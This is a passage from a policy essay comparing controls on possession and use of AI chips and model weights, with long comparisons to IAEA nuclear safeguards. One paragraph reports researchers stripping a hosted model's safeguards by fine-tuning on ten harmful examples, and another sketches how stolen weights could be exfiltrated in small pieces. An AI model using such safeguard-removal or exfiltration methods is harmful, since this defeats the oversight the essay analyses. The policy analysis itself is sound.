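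Ng and Perault's approach works much better against a bank whose lending software discriminates against some applicants than against an anonymous attacker in another country, because the authorities know who runs the bank's software and a court can order compensation. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a scenario in which AI agents commit 10,000 frauds in a day. The police would have to respond to each fraud, and the model's developer might face no consequences. A provider that supervised its users might be able to stop all the frauds by closing a few accounts.

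Perault's own firm, a16z, accepts some rules on the technology. Its paper *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation* suggests that a federal office could test whether models help with chemical, biological or nuclear attacks. It also suggests requiring developers to publish basic facts about their more powerful models. It does not propose identity checks for people who rent computing power.

### Two customers with identical clusters

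Suppose a university laboratory and a front company for a foreign weapons programme each rent 1,000 H100s from the same data centre for 60 days. The laboratory is training a model to design antibiotics, and the front company is training one to design toxins.

Suppose a front company and a university in a restricted country both rent chips in a data centre. Regulators learn nothing about either from a possession rule, because the data centre's owner holds the chips. If the two tried to buy chips instead, the front company would pass an export check as long as it was registered in a friendly country and hid its real owner. The university would probably fail, even if it was working on antibiotics.

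An identity check has a better chance of telling them apart. The university has known staff and public sources of funding. The front company may have genuine registration papers, but it has no history of research and may struggle to explain where its money comes from. *Governing Through the Cloud* warns that customers can falsify much of the information that providers routinely collect. To uncover a skilled front company, a provider might have to commission an intelligence report on its owners, as banks sometimes do for risky clients. Under Egan and Heim's proposal, however, neither customer would face a check, because each would perform about 2 × 10²⁴ operations, 2% of the threshold. An identity check also would not reveal a university scientist who was secretly working on toxins.

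The meter would record 1.44 million chip-hours for each customer, a reliable figure because customers can hardly alter a provider's billing data. The clusters' power consumption and internal traffic would probably show that both customers were training models. *Governing Through the Cloud* describes one set of experiments in which software used such data to distinguish ten types of AI model with 95% accuracy. The paper cautions that commercial workloads are more varied than those in the experiments, and that even a 5% error rate may be too high if a mistake means reporting an innocent customer to the government. In any case, a model for designing antibiotics and one for designing toxins could be of the same type. The meter would expose the front company only if it had lied about something measurable, for instance by claiming to run a public chatbot when its cluster exchanged hardly any data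 with the internet.

Only a content log would give direct evidence of each customer's purpose. It would show that one customer was training on data about bacteria and the other on data about poisons. This would not prove harmful intent, because scientists also study poisons to develop antidotes, and an expert would have to judge the rest of the work. The log would also expose the university's unpublished research, and computing providers deliberately design their services so that they can't see such content. *Governing Through the Cloud* suggests that secure hardware may eventually let customers prove particular facts about their work without revealing the rest.

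A provider would therefore do best to check identities first, at a much lower threshold than Egan and Heim proposed for general-purpose models, and ask for evidence about the work only when a customer looks suspicious. This would spare the university most of the intrusion, but it would miss a front company with a convincing history.

### Who holds the chips and weights

All these checks work only if the data centre's owner is willing to carry them out. An owner who sympathised with the weapons programme could accept false papers or delete the records. Use control therefore depends indirectly on possession control, because somebody has to keep chips and weights away from owners who would not supervise their customers.

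Supporters of use control largely accept this. Egan and Heim would prefer to persuade other countries to join their scheme, but they say the United States could ultimately enforce it by threatening to withhold chips. According to the Carnegie Endowment, the bureau's authority over what foreign data centres rent out comes from the conditions it can attach to chip exports. Ansari assessed 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict the use of models after training and found that 15 could draw on technology already in commercial use, but that none was adequate against a highly capable state that ran the model itself.

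The holder also has to prevent theft. *Governing Through the Cloud* judges that good commercial security can stop most opportunistic attackers but is almost certainly inadequate against hackers who work for a state.

Still, controlling use reduces the work of controlling possession. A government that controls only possession has to judge every buyer. If it also controls use, it can concentrate on a small number of large providers and require them to check everyone else. Egan and Heim expected their scheme to affect only a few US companies, such as Microsoft, Google and Amazon.

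Controlling possession also requires controlling use. As Lennart Heim remarked in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, AI chips differ from missiles because people can use them remotely. INF Tech, for example, did this by renting chips in Indonesia.

The combination works only while the supervised chips and models are better than the alternatives. A customer refused by every supervised provider may turn to an open-weight model or a data centre that uses Chinese chips. Customer checks also do not help when the provider itself is the danger. Egan and Heim suggest extending the duties to companies that train models on their own chips, but such a company would be supervising itself, so an outsider would have to verify its records.

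## Two views that reject the choice

Most detailed proposals for governing AI include controls on both possession and use, because their drafters think each does something the other cannot. Other writers doubt either will keep a dangerous capability away from determined people for long. They want governments to do more to prepare for a time when anyone can have it.

### Using both controls together

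Limiting possession reduces the number of places where someone has to monitor use. The treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted would do this by keeping all but the smallest clusters in declared facilities. Supervised access, in turn, supports limits on possession by giving people who may not hold chips or weights a lawful way to use them. A company that can rent what it needs has less reason to buy from a smuggler.

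*The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) compares restricting access alone with restricting it while also offering subsidised, monitored cloud computing. If a government only restricts access, Gomes expects people to turn to smuggled chips, offshore providers and models that nobody supervises. If it also offers the cloud computing, more of them should stay where auditors can check their work. People who want to avoid oversight would still leave, but investigators would have an easier job because fewer of the smugglers' customers would be harmless.

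Controls on possession and controls on use also depend on each other. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that US chip controls depend on somebody being able to detect diversion and stop banned companies from renting equivalent computing power, which the controls themselves do not do. Rules on use depend on the threat to withhold chips. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests, for example, that a chip export licence might cap how much computing a foreign provider sells to customers outside the United States. A provider that broke the cap would risk losing its next delivery of chips.

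*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements and sorts their measures by purpose. Some measures keep newly made chips within monitored facilities, some look for chips hidden elsewhere, and some stop the operators of monitored chips from doing forbidden work. All eight proposals combine limits on possession with checks on use. Nuclear governance also combines them, since suppliers restrict sensitive exports and inspectors check what states do with the material they have.

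Under the plan by Al Ramiah and colleagues, one of the eight, countries would agree on common export controls for chips, enforce these themselves, and add customer checks and licences at home. Al Ramiah and colleagues value export controls because they can stop a buyer from gathering a dangerous number of chips. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) also combines both kinds of control.

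### The cost of two regimes

Running both kinds of control could cost twice as much as running one. A government would need officials to track the chips, and providers would need staff to check customers and investigate suspicious use. Worse, each group might relax, assuming the other will catch what it misses. The H200 licences carry this risk because they rely on Chinese buyers to carry out checks that IAPS doubts anyone can verify.

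Koopmanschap and Barten found that existing proposals cover the different tasks unevenly. Seven of the eight would send inspectors into data centres, but only two include measures to detect illegal trade in chips, and only one would restrict cloud access for countries outside the agreement. These counts cover only proposals, so they cannot show that officials running both regimes would neglect one of them, but they suggest which parts officials might forget.

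Running both regimes should cost less than twice as much as running one, because they share much of their work, including the register of chips. If a coalition can track every new chip, it has to search for hidden ones only once, when the agreement begins. When inspectors cannot tell what the chips in a monitored building are doing, the operator can cut the power to all of them at once.

Relying on one control also has drawbacks. The United States restricted chip shipments to China for four years while Chinese companies legally trained models on rented chips abroad. The risk of neglecting a control is therefore a better reason for caution than expense, and a government could guard against it by testing each control as though the other did not exist.

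However, combining the controls helps little if dangerous work comes to need very few chips. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that governments will still be able to track new chips and monitor declared facilities, though at a rising cost as more people become able to break the rules. The search for hidden chips would fail first, because satellites may miss data centres that draw less than 10 megawatts, which is enough to power roughly 10,000 H100s.

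### Preparing for wide availability

*Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), by the AI policy researcher Helen Toner, responds to the strategy of Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang. Toner agrees that AI could make it much easier for terrorists to attack power grids or make biological weapons, but thinks that trying to keep such AI from terrorists indefinitely would fail and would damage everyone else's freedom.

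The argument depends on what a government is trying to control. If it wants to limit who can build the most advanced models, chip controls are realistic, because these models currently require enormous clusters. If it wants to prevent anyone from getting a particular capability, such as help for a novice to make smallpox, the task gets harder every year. The first model with that capability may need one of the world's best clusters, but a couple of years later a model with similar capability can often run on a gaming chip in a laptop.

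Toner asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a small nuclear bomb kept shrinking. Inspectors could start by watching large stocks of uranium and a few enrichment plants, but they would eventually have to watch anyone with enough land, since ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. As the amount shrank, the controls would intrude on more people and stop fewer bombs.

Instead, Toner wants societies to use what she calls the adaptation buffer, the time between the first clear warning of a dangerous capability and the point when anyone can get it. They could use it to build better defences against hackers and diseases. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) had already proposed reducing the harm a capability does once it has spread, as a complement to restrictions. Lennart Heim and Markus Anderljung, who co-wrote the paper, have also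 argued for governing computing power.

### How fast AI gets cheaper to run

Toner's argument is stronger the faster a given capability becomes cheap. Roodman and Bye (2026) measured this for the research group Epoch AI in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*. They calculated the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games, and found that it falls by about 47% every quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, for example, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Just under 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna could do the same for 0.04 cents a question.

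An earlier estimate, in *The Price of Progress* (2025), put the fall at between five- and tenfold a year. For a task that costs $100,000 today, the estimates give:

| Fall per year | After one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5-fold | $20,000 | $4,000 | $800 |
| 10-fold | $10,000 | $1,000 | $100 |
| 13-fold | $7,700 | $590 | $46 |

Even at the slowest of these rates, a task that only an organisation can afford today would be affordable for many individuals in three years. Costs may also fall sooner than the table suggests, because Roodman and Bye found that the cost of achieving a score falls about 75-fold a year when the score is new, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later.

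Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, found a much slower fall by a different measure. Adjusted for the models' ability, list prices per token (the small unit of text by which providers charge) fell by about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026. Zhu could not establish any fall in the price of completing a task, but had data on too few of the cheapest models to test Epoch AI's estimate. Zhu also tracks prices across the whole market, while Roodman and Bye track the cheapest model that is good enough. An attacker would look for the cheapest, so Roodman and Bye's figure is more relevant to misuse, as long as benchmark scores are a fair guide to what attackers can do. Roodman and Bye call benchmarks an imperfect proxy. A real attack may also take many attempts and some human work, which may not get cheaper at the same rate.

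These are prices for running models that are already trained. They matter most for controls that depend on how much money or computing a customer uses. Suppose a cloud provider investigates every customer who spends more than $10,000. It would notice someone carrying out the $100,000 task this year, but would miss the same task next year, when it would cost $7,700. To stay as strict, the provider would have to lower its threshold to about $770 after one year and $59 after two, by which time it would be investigating many ordinary customers.

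Training thresholds weaken more slowly, because Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds a year. A fixed threshold would still catch the largest new models, but it would miss some that have the ability officials were worried about when they set it. Sastry and colleagues recommend that governments periodically review which computing technologies they control. At these rates, a review at least once a year seems warranted.

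Falling prices do much less to weaken controls based on who the users are or what they ask. The provider of a hosted model can refuse to help with a biological weapon whether the answer costs $1,000 or a cent. That protection lasts until somebody publishes the weights of a model with the same capability.

### Restrictions that drive people out of sight

Gomes goes further than Toner and argues that restricting open-weight models can leave people less safe. Most countries cannot train a leading model, but they can download one, run it on their own computers and adapt it to their needs. Without that option, some of their companies and agencies will depend on foreign providers, and others will find unofficial copies that no authority knows about.

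The evidence for this shift is mixed. Gomes cites a smuggling network that moved at least $160 million worth of advanced Nvidia chips before US authorities broke it up, and a Gartner survey in which 69% of organisations knew or suspected that staff were using AI tools their employer had banned. Both are signs that people evade restrictions, but they do not establish that restrictions increase harm, because some would-be attackers may give up. An employee who secretly uses a public chatbot is also still using a hosted model, whose provider can see what the employee asks. Gomes accepts that restrictions can reduce real risks, especially from extreme capabilities, but argues that displacement may cancel the benefit.

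Keeping weights private does not solve the whole problem either. Gomes describes an experiment in which researchers weakened a hosted model's safeguards by retraining it on as few as ten harmful examples, for less than $0.20. The same attack worked on an open-weight model. But the provider of a hosted model can inspect or refuse retraining requests, which nobody can do for a model that strangers have downloaded.

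Gomes would control use through the chips, without restricting who may hold the weights. New chips would produce a signed record of any large training run, and would have to check in regularly with an authority or lose some of their abilities. These controls would not cover chips that people already own, which could keep running for years.

### Building defences instead

The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan also object to relying on restrictions. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, they estimate that open-weight models and public access to hosted ones make a new capability widely available within a few months. A country with many separate defences can survive the failure of one, but a country that depends on restrictions alone has nothing to fall back on if a breakthrough suddenly makes dangerous models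 cheap to train.

Kapoor and Narayanan's best example comes from cybersecurity. For years, anyone has been able to download programs that find software flaws on a scale no human can match. Defenders gained more from these programs than attackers did, partly because defenders had better access to the systems they were testing. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that such transitions can be painful, and recall that teenagers could bring down major websites in the early days of the internet.

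The example is less reassuring for biology, where a company cannot send everyone a patch overnight. Kapoor and Narayanan reply that a biological attack also takes materials, equipment and practical skill, and that governments can guard these without restricting AI. Governments could, for instance, require better screening of synthetic DNA orders.

Kapoor and Narayanan returned to the subject with Rishi Bommasani in November 2026, when the three announced a new research organisation, STABL. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) write in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that resilience, "the most neglected component today, must become central". They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, but say that slowing the pace of change can gain valuable time.

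### Making use of a delay

Toner, too, supports keeping the newest models private for a while. When she presses people who call for nonproliferation, many tell her they want to delay open releases by only a year or two. On misuse, at least, they and Toner disagree less about what to do next than about whether restrictions can be a permanent solution.

A delay is worthwhile if it helps defenders protect themselves in time. Suppose that a new model can attack the control systems of waterworks, and that the waterworks need 18 months to protect themselves. If anyone can download an equally capable model after six months, the waterworks will be exposed for a year. Developers could halve that period by holding back open releases for another six months. Researchers could eliminate the remaining six months by warning the waterworks six months before the first model appears. Toner therefore wants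 better forecasts of dangerous capabilities as well as short delays to open releases.

Somebody also has to check that the defenders are making progress. Toner lists possible defences, with the warning that she is not an expert in cybersecurity or biosecurity, and most of them suggest a practical test:

| Defence | What would show that the time was used |
|---|---|
| Better security for power grids, hospitals and other essential services | Operators fix serious flaws within days, and testers using the newest models find fewer ways in |
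| New security tools built with the best models | Most organisations have the tools before attackers can get equally capable models |
| Plans for recovering from a major cyberattack | Operators restore their services quickly in realistic exercises |
| Screening of orders for synthetic DNA | Undercover buyers cannot obtain dangerous sequences from any supplier |
| Disease detection, vaccines and protective equipment | Laboratories spot an unfamiliar pathogen sooner, and manufacturers can deliver supplies within weeks |

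Officials would have to take these measurements at the start of the delay and again before it ends. New budgets and strategies would not be enough, since a hospital can receive a grant and remain easy to hack. Setting the targets in advance would also help. Kapoor and Narayanan warn that demands for government power will keep growing unless supporters of restrictions say where they would stop. A published target would give officials a reason to lift a restriction once defenders had met it.

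The US government had made little use of its time to build resilience when Kapoor and Narayanan wrote their essay in 2026. They describe its work as underwhelming and could point to no concrete federal action, even on widely supported measures such as audits of AI developers. They say this is because resilience requires Congress, several agencies and thousands of local organisations to act, whereas a president can act alone to restrict a few AI companies. The same difficulty counts against their own proposal, which protects people only if the defences are built.

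Toner admits that even a determined effort could fail. Some defences may take too long to build, or several new threats may arrive within a few years. She is also much less confident that adaptation would work against AI systems that escape human control. People have long protected themselves from one another's new weapons, but they have never lived with machines more capable than they are.

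## What nuclear safeguards did about the same choice

Since 1946, governments have had to choose between controlling possession of nuclear technology and controlling its use. Uranium and plutonium can fuel power stations or bombs, and most of the work for either requires the same plants and skills. An early American plan would have taken the dangerous plants out of national control. Under the system governments eventually adopted, countries keep the plants and inspectors check that no nuclear material goes missing.

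### The 1946 plan to own the dangerous plants

*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946) advised the US government on what to propose to the United Nations. It came from a committee led by Dean Acheson, then US under-secretary of state, and David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority. The committee first considered letting every country keep its own nuclear plants if it promised not to make bombs and admitted international inspectors, but unanimously rejected the idea.

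One reason was that legitimate and illicit plants look nearly the same for most of the process, so inspectors would have to understand a plant as well as its operators did. The committee cited an estimate that a single uranium enrichment plant would need 300 inspectors. They would have to question staff of every rank and track where scientists were working. The committee doubted that talented people would want such a job, and it expected inspectors who did no research to fall behind the people they were checking. Above all, each country would suspect its rivals of cheating, which would give it a reason to cheat too.

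The committee proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would own the uranium mines and the plants that make bomb material, and would carry out all research on nuclear explosives. Countries could do less dangerous work under licence, such as medical research and running safer types of power reactor. The committee did not want the Authority to run everything, because such a broad monopoly might have made the plan impossible. It expected the line between safe and dangerous work to move, and wanted the Authority to keep reviewing it.

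Inspection was still vital to the plan, but it would be much simpler. If only the Authority may mine uranium, an inspector who finds anyone else's mine does not have to establish what the ore is for, because, in the committee's words, "the mere fact of their mining or possessing it becomes illegal". This is the basic argument for controlling possession, and supporters of chip controls still rely on it when they favor rules that ignore the buyer's purpose.

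The argument depended on uranium being scarce and irreplaceable. The committee explained in its full text, *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, that nobody could make a bomb without uranium, which occurs in high concentrations only in special geological conditions. Control would have been much harder if bombs could have been made from clay or iron.

The Soviet Union rejected a version of the plan, known as the Baruch Plan, and no international body ever took over the plants.

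### The treaty bargain

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, lets countries own nuclear plants and material but restricts what they may do with them. Five members may keep their nuclear weapons. The others promise never to make any, but may hold uranium and plutonium for peaceful purposes. In return they accept safeguards, which are checks by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* points out that the treaty requires these checks, so a country that breaks its safeguards agreement also breaks the treaty.

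US State Department planners privately warned from the start that, under this bargain, a member could stockpile bomb-usable fuel, call it peaceful, and come within weeks of having a nuclear arsenal, according to *A Fresh Examination of the Proliferation Dangers of Light Water Reactors* (Gilinsky, Miller and Hubbard, 2004).

Enrichment and reprocessing can each produce material for power stations or for bombs. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the form of uranium that most easily sustains a chain reaction, and reprocessing extracts plutonium from used reactor fuel. The centrifuges that enrich uranium for a power station can also enrich it for a bomb if the operator rearranges them. The main supplier countries therefore restrict exports of both technologies through the Nuclear Suppliers Group, but the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty does not forbid members to develop their own.

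The suppliers' export offices do some of what the Atomic Development Authority would have done, but they have no power over a country that builds its own centrifuges.

The treaty has worked better than Acheson and Lilienthal's committee might have expected. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) found that no country had acquired nuclear weapons while it was a member, although seven had tried. North Korea announced its withdrawal several years before it acquired them. Export controls, intelligence agencies and sometimes air strikes have also held countries back, so this record does not prove that inspection alone is enough.

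### How inspectors account for nuclear material

Inspectors do not try to read a government's intentions. In most plants nobody can make a bomb without first taking material away, so inspectors check whether any has gone. They do this by accounting for it much as an auditor accounts for stock in a warehouse:

1. The country declares its nuclear plants and how much material each one holds.
2. The operator divides each plant into material balance areas, such as a store or a processing line, and measures everything that enters or leaves each area.
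3. At the end of the period, usually a year, the operator measures what is there.
4. The operator adds receipts to the opening stock, then subtracts shipments and the closing stock. The result is the material unaccounted for.
5. IAEA inspectors check the records and repeat some of the measurements.

Suppose a store starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 200 kg and ships 180 kg. According to its records, 520 kg should remain. If the measured stock is 512 kg, the material unaccounted for is 8 kg.

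The amount of material unaccounted for is rarely zero, even in a plant where nobody has stolen or diverted any, because instruments are imperfect and powder sticks to equipment. The IAEA judges losses against a "significant quantity", its estimate of how much material a country needs for one bomb. It also sets a target time for inspectors to detect a loss of that size, based on how quickly a country could turn the material into a weapon.

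| Material | Significant quantity | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | One month |
| Highly enriched uranium (at least 20% uranium-235) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | One month |
| Used reactor fuel | The plutonium in about two fuel assemblies | Three months |
| Low-enriched or natural uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | One year |

The IAEA may allow itself more time in countries where it is satisfied that there is no secret nuclear work. Critics think the quantities are too large. Baker reports arguments that a bomb could need between a half and an eighth as much material.

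Inspectors cannot weigh everything every month, so they use seals and cameras between counts. If the seal on a container is intact and the camera shows that nobody has touched it, inspectors can still rely on the last measurement. The seals are hard to counterfeit, which stops a thief from replacing a broken seal with a copy.

During a visit, inspectors measure many containers roughly and a random sample precisely. The rough measurements should reveal whether a lot of material has been removed from a few containers, and the precise ones should reveal whether a little has been removed from many. For the most sensitive material, the IAEA aims for a 90% to 95% chance of detecting a diversion.

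### How much a large plant can lose unnoticed

Small measurement errors add up in a plant that handles tonnes of plutonium. In 1990 Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology calculated the effect of these errors for the Rokkasho reprocessing plant in Japan, which is designed to process 800 tonnes of used fuel a year. Lyman (2005) recounts the calculation in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*

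The plant would handle about 7,480 kg of plutonium a year. Measurements at such plants were typically uncertain by about 1%, or 75 kg. Inspectors therefore have to decide how large a loss should raise the alarm. If they want no more than a 5% chance of a false alarm, they have to set the threshold at 1.645 times the uncertainty, or about 123 kg. But a real loss of exactly 123 kg would raise the alarm only half the time, since measurement errors could push the result either way. To have a 95% chance of detecting a loss, it must exceed the threshold by another 123 kg. The smallest loss that inspectors can reliably detect is therefore:

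3.29 × 0.01 × 7,480 kg = 246 kg

That is almost 31 significant quantities. A loss of one significant quantity, the 8 kg that the IAEA defines as enough for one bomb, would trigger the alarm about 6% of the time, only slightly more often than when nothing is missing.

Better instruments would help, but the uncertainty would have to fall from 1% to about 0.03% to detect a loss of 8 kg in a year. Lyman notes that the IAEA still expected an uncertainty of 1% in 2001. More frequent counts would also help, because less plutonium passes through the plant between them. By the same formula, a monthly count could reliably detect a loss of about 20 kg and a weekly count a loss of about 5 kg. But a full count of a large plant takes about a week, so a plant that did one every week would have no time to process fuel. Operators can instead estimate how much material is inside the running equipment, but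 this adds errors. A thief could also take a little each week and stay below the detection threshold.

These problems occurred at a plutonium fuel factory in Tokai, Japan, where plutonium powder began sticking to the equipment soon after the factory opened in 1988. By 1994, about 69 kg was unaccounted for. The IAEA wanted the operator to cut open the sealed work cabinets and measure what was inside, but the operator resisted until a campaign group publicized the dispute. The operator then spent $100 million on cleaning and replacing equipment, and in November 1996 it announced that the amount unaccounted for was below 10 kg.

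At the Thorp reprocessing plant in Britain, a broken pipe leaked liquid containing about 190 kg of plutonium into the building. Nobody noticed the growing loss for eight months. The staff who kept the plutonium accounts gave the first warning, in March 2005, because several safety instruments were not working. The accounts revealed the loss, but far too late to meet a goal of detecting losses within one month.

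In a 2014 press release, *IAEA Cannot Safeguard Nuclear Facilities against Theft, Diversion of Bomb-Grade Material*, the Nuclear Proliferation Prevention Project came to much the same conclusion as Miller. It said that if enough material for many bombs were removed from fuel plants, inspectors still could not be confident of detecting it in time.

Baker found no case of a country trying to divert a significant quantity of nuclear material from a plant under full safeguards. This is reassuring, although the material accounts of the largest plants could not have revealed a small diversion. Seals, cameras and surprise visits make diversion riskier than the accounts alone would. Countries that wanted a bomb have generally preferred to build plants that inspectors did not know about.

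### Iraq and undeclared sites

Iraq came close to making nuclear weapons while IAEA inspectors were visiting regularly. Part of the secret programme was in buildings next to the ones they inspected. Other governments learned how far the programme had gone only after Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, when the UN Security Council gave inspectors much greater powers.

The inspectors had missed the programme because their agreement with Iraq covered only the sites that Iraq declared. Baker collects several explanations for this gap. The negotiators had assumed that intelligence agencies would find and report any secret plant, that most countries could not build a complete set of plants on their own, and that governments would never let inspectors go wherever they liked. Iran, Libya and Syria later turned out to have built secret nuclear facilities under the same kind of agreement.

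In response, governments negotiated the Additional Protocol, which a country can accept on top of its basic agreement. The country must then tell the IAEA about its uranium mines, centrifuge factories and nuclear research that uses no nuclear material. With some exceptions, inspectors can visit any location at 24 hours' notice and wipe surfaces to test for traces of uranium or plutonium. Arms Control Association's *Strengthening Nuclear Safeguards* describes the power to investigate undeclared work as the main innovation.

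By 2021 the Additional Protocol was in force in 132 countries that also had full safeguards agreements. The IAEA was still evaluating whether 60 of them had any undeclared material or activities.

The right to go anywhere is of limited use to inspectors who do not know where to look, and the IAEA has no reliable method of its own for finding a hidden plant. Baker examined the four countries where the IAEA had investigated sites that turned out to be secret nuclear facilities. In Syria, North Korea and Iran, it investigated mainly because intelligence agencies had told it about the sites. In Iraq, it relied on powers it gained after the war.

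Chip registers have the same limitation because they list only chips that somebody declares or a manufacturer reports. Scher and colleagues try to deal with this in their draft treaty by requiring governments to search for existing clusters. The nuclear record suggests that the treaty should also give inspectors the right to visit undeclared sites from the start, and that inspectors will need help from intelligence agencies to use that right.

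### Iran and lost access

On 12 June 2025 Iran told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it the next day, but that day Israel began a 12-day bombing campaign, which the United States joined. The inspectors still have not seen the plant, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). In November 2026 the IAEA told its members that it did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held nuclear material.

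Iran has not let inspectors return to any of the bombed sites. On 19 November 2026 the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused it of "stonewalling", as Murphy (2026) reported in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*. In the previous quarter, inspectors had visited only the undamaged power station at Bushehr, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and European Powers Press Iran to Restore IAEA Site Access* (2026). Iran cited security concerns, among other reasons. Nuclear sites had also come under attack in a second war, which began in February 2026, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*.

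The IAEA's latest figure for Iran's most sensitive uranium is therefore old. EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026) reports that the agency still used an estimate of 440.9 kg, dated 13 June 2025, and could not establish the stock's current size, composition or location. Iran had enriched this uranium to as much as 60%, and at that level it would contain about 265 kg of uranium-235, or between ten and eleven significant quantities. The IAEA aims to detect the loss of even one within a month, but by mid-November 2026 its inspectors had been unable to check the stock for 17 months.

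The old accounts still have some value, because if inspectors return and find only 300 kg, they will know to ask about the other 140 kg. But accounts cannot force a government to admit inspectors. The IAEA can report a country to the UN Security Council if it cannot verify that the country is complying, even without proof that material was diverted. The treaty sets no penalty, however, so other governments have to decide what to do.

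A country that expelled chip inspectors could likewise keep using the chips in its own data centres.

Governments may also worry that an enemy would use a list of data centres prepared for inspectors to choose targets, and Iran's experience is unlikely to reassure them. But Baker points out that nearly every country has disclosed its nuclear energy sites to the IAEA, and that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear missiles were based.

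### Comparing nuclear material with chips and weights

AI chips are easier to account for than plutonium in some ways and harder in others, but this kind of accounting hardly works for model weights.

| | Nuclear material | AI chips | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| How precisely inspectors can count | To within a measurement error | Almost exactly, by serial number | They can count only the copies they know of |
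| Whether a theft leaves a gap | Yes, but the error may hide it | Yes, unless the thief leaves a convincing fake | No, if the thief makes a copy |
| How much is dangerous | Roughly constant | Less each year | One copy |
| Whether the owner can misuse it without moving it | Usually not, except in enrichment plants | Yes | Yes |
| What might reveal a secret site | Radioactive particles | Power use and heat, if the site is large | Very little |

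Unlike nuclear material, chips do not stick to pipes or dissolve in acid. Baker describes how inspectors could account for them by choosing serial numbers at random from the register, asking the operator to produce those chips, and checking them for tampering. Operators might have to keep new chips on site for a minimum period, so that they could not claim to have just shipped the ones an inspector asked for.

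An inspector can detect a large theft of chips by checking a small sample. If 10,000 chips disappeared from a register of one million, Baker's formula gives an inspector who checks about 230 serial numbers a 90% chance of picking at least one of the missing chips. By comparison, if 1% of the plutonium disappeared from Miller's plant, the annual count would trigger an alarm only about a quarter of the time. Small thefts of chips are still difficult to detect this way, since the inspector would have to check about 23,000 serial numbers to have the same chance of catching a theft of 100.

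Baker would add cameras in data centres, checks on the output of chip factories, and visits to suspicious sites. Anyone trying to use many chips secretly would have to get past at least five kinds of check. A count can show that chips are missing but not where they went, as happened with the company Megaspeed, which the next section describes.

Deciding how many missing chips should matter is harder. The IAEA can keep using 8 kg of plutonium as its "significant quantity" because the physics of a bomb does not change, even if critics dispute the exact figure. Chips have no such constant, because better algorithms keep reducing the number needed. At the rate Scher and colleagues cite, a significant quantity of 10,000 H100s would fall to about 3,300 after a year, or to about 1,450 of the newest chips if they were 2.3 times as fast. A register therefore has to record computing power as well as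 the number of chips.

Nuclear inspectors have faced a milder version of this problem, since modern centrifuges enrich uranium faster than those in use when the IAEA set its detection times. The IAEA could introduce new inspection technology by majority vote, but updating its rules through the Additional Protocol required separate approval from each country, which took years. An agreement on chips would be easier to keep up to date if its members could change the thresholds by vote.

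The biggest difference between plutonium and chips is that a chip's owner can break the rules without moving the chip. A power station's operator has to remove plutonium before anyone can make a bomb from it, so inspectors learn a lot from an intact seal. But a data centre's operator can switch from a permitted training run to a forbidden one while every chip stays in place.

Enrichment plants are the closest nuclear equivalent, because an operator can rearrange the same centrifuges to make bomb material. Inspectors deal with this partly by making surprise visits and looking for the distinctive particles that highly enriched uranium leaves behind. Baker knows of no similar trace from a forbidden training run and no nuclear precedent for checking what software does. He suggests building chips that keep a tamper-evident record of their activity, which inspectors could check without seeing the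 owner's code or data. Such chips still need research, and inspectors would have to make sure that nobody had disabled the record.

Baker is nevertheless cautiously optimistic about agreements on training runs that need thousands of chips. He argues that, with enough preparation, the main obstacles would be no worse than those governments overcame in nuclear arms control. Governments should develop ways to inspect chips without exposing secrets, and start with a modest system that they can strengthen later. The IAEA's inspections expanded in this way, from research reactors to all declared plants and finally to undeclared ones. But one of the big improvements came only after Iraq had nearly built a bomb, and if governments wait for a similar shock over AI, the dangerous model may already exist by then.

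Stock accounts do not help much with weights. Suppose a developer declares one set of weights and a thief copies the file. The developer had one set at the start of the year, received and shipped none, and still has one at the end. The material unaccounted for is zero, so the accounts do not reveal the theft.

Inspectors would have to detect the copying itself. American and Soviet inspectors once did similar work at a few missile factories, watching the exits and examining anything large enough to contain a banned missile. A model's weights can leave a building on a portable drive or through the cables that carry its answers to users. The weights are much larger than any ordinary answer, so unusually heavy traffic might reveal a theft, but a patient thief could send them out in small pieces.

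## Can chips and model weights be kept from those who should not have them?

US export controls have not kept advanced AI chips out of China, though they seem to have reduced the number that get there. Smugglers move chips by the thousand, and journalists or prosecutors sometimes notice. But a thief needs only one copy of a model's weights, and the owner may never find out.

### How many chips smugglers have taken to China

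Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had taken chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s to China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The figure excludes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

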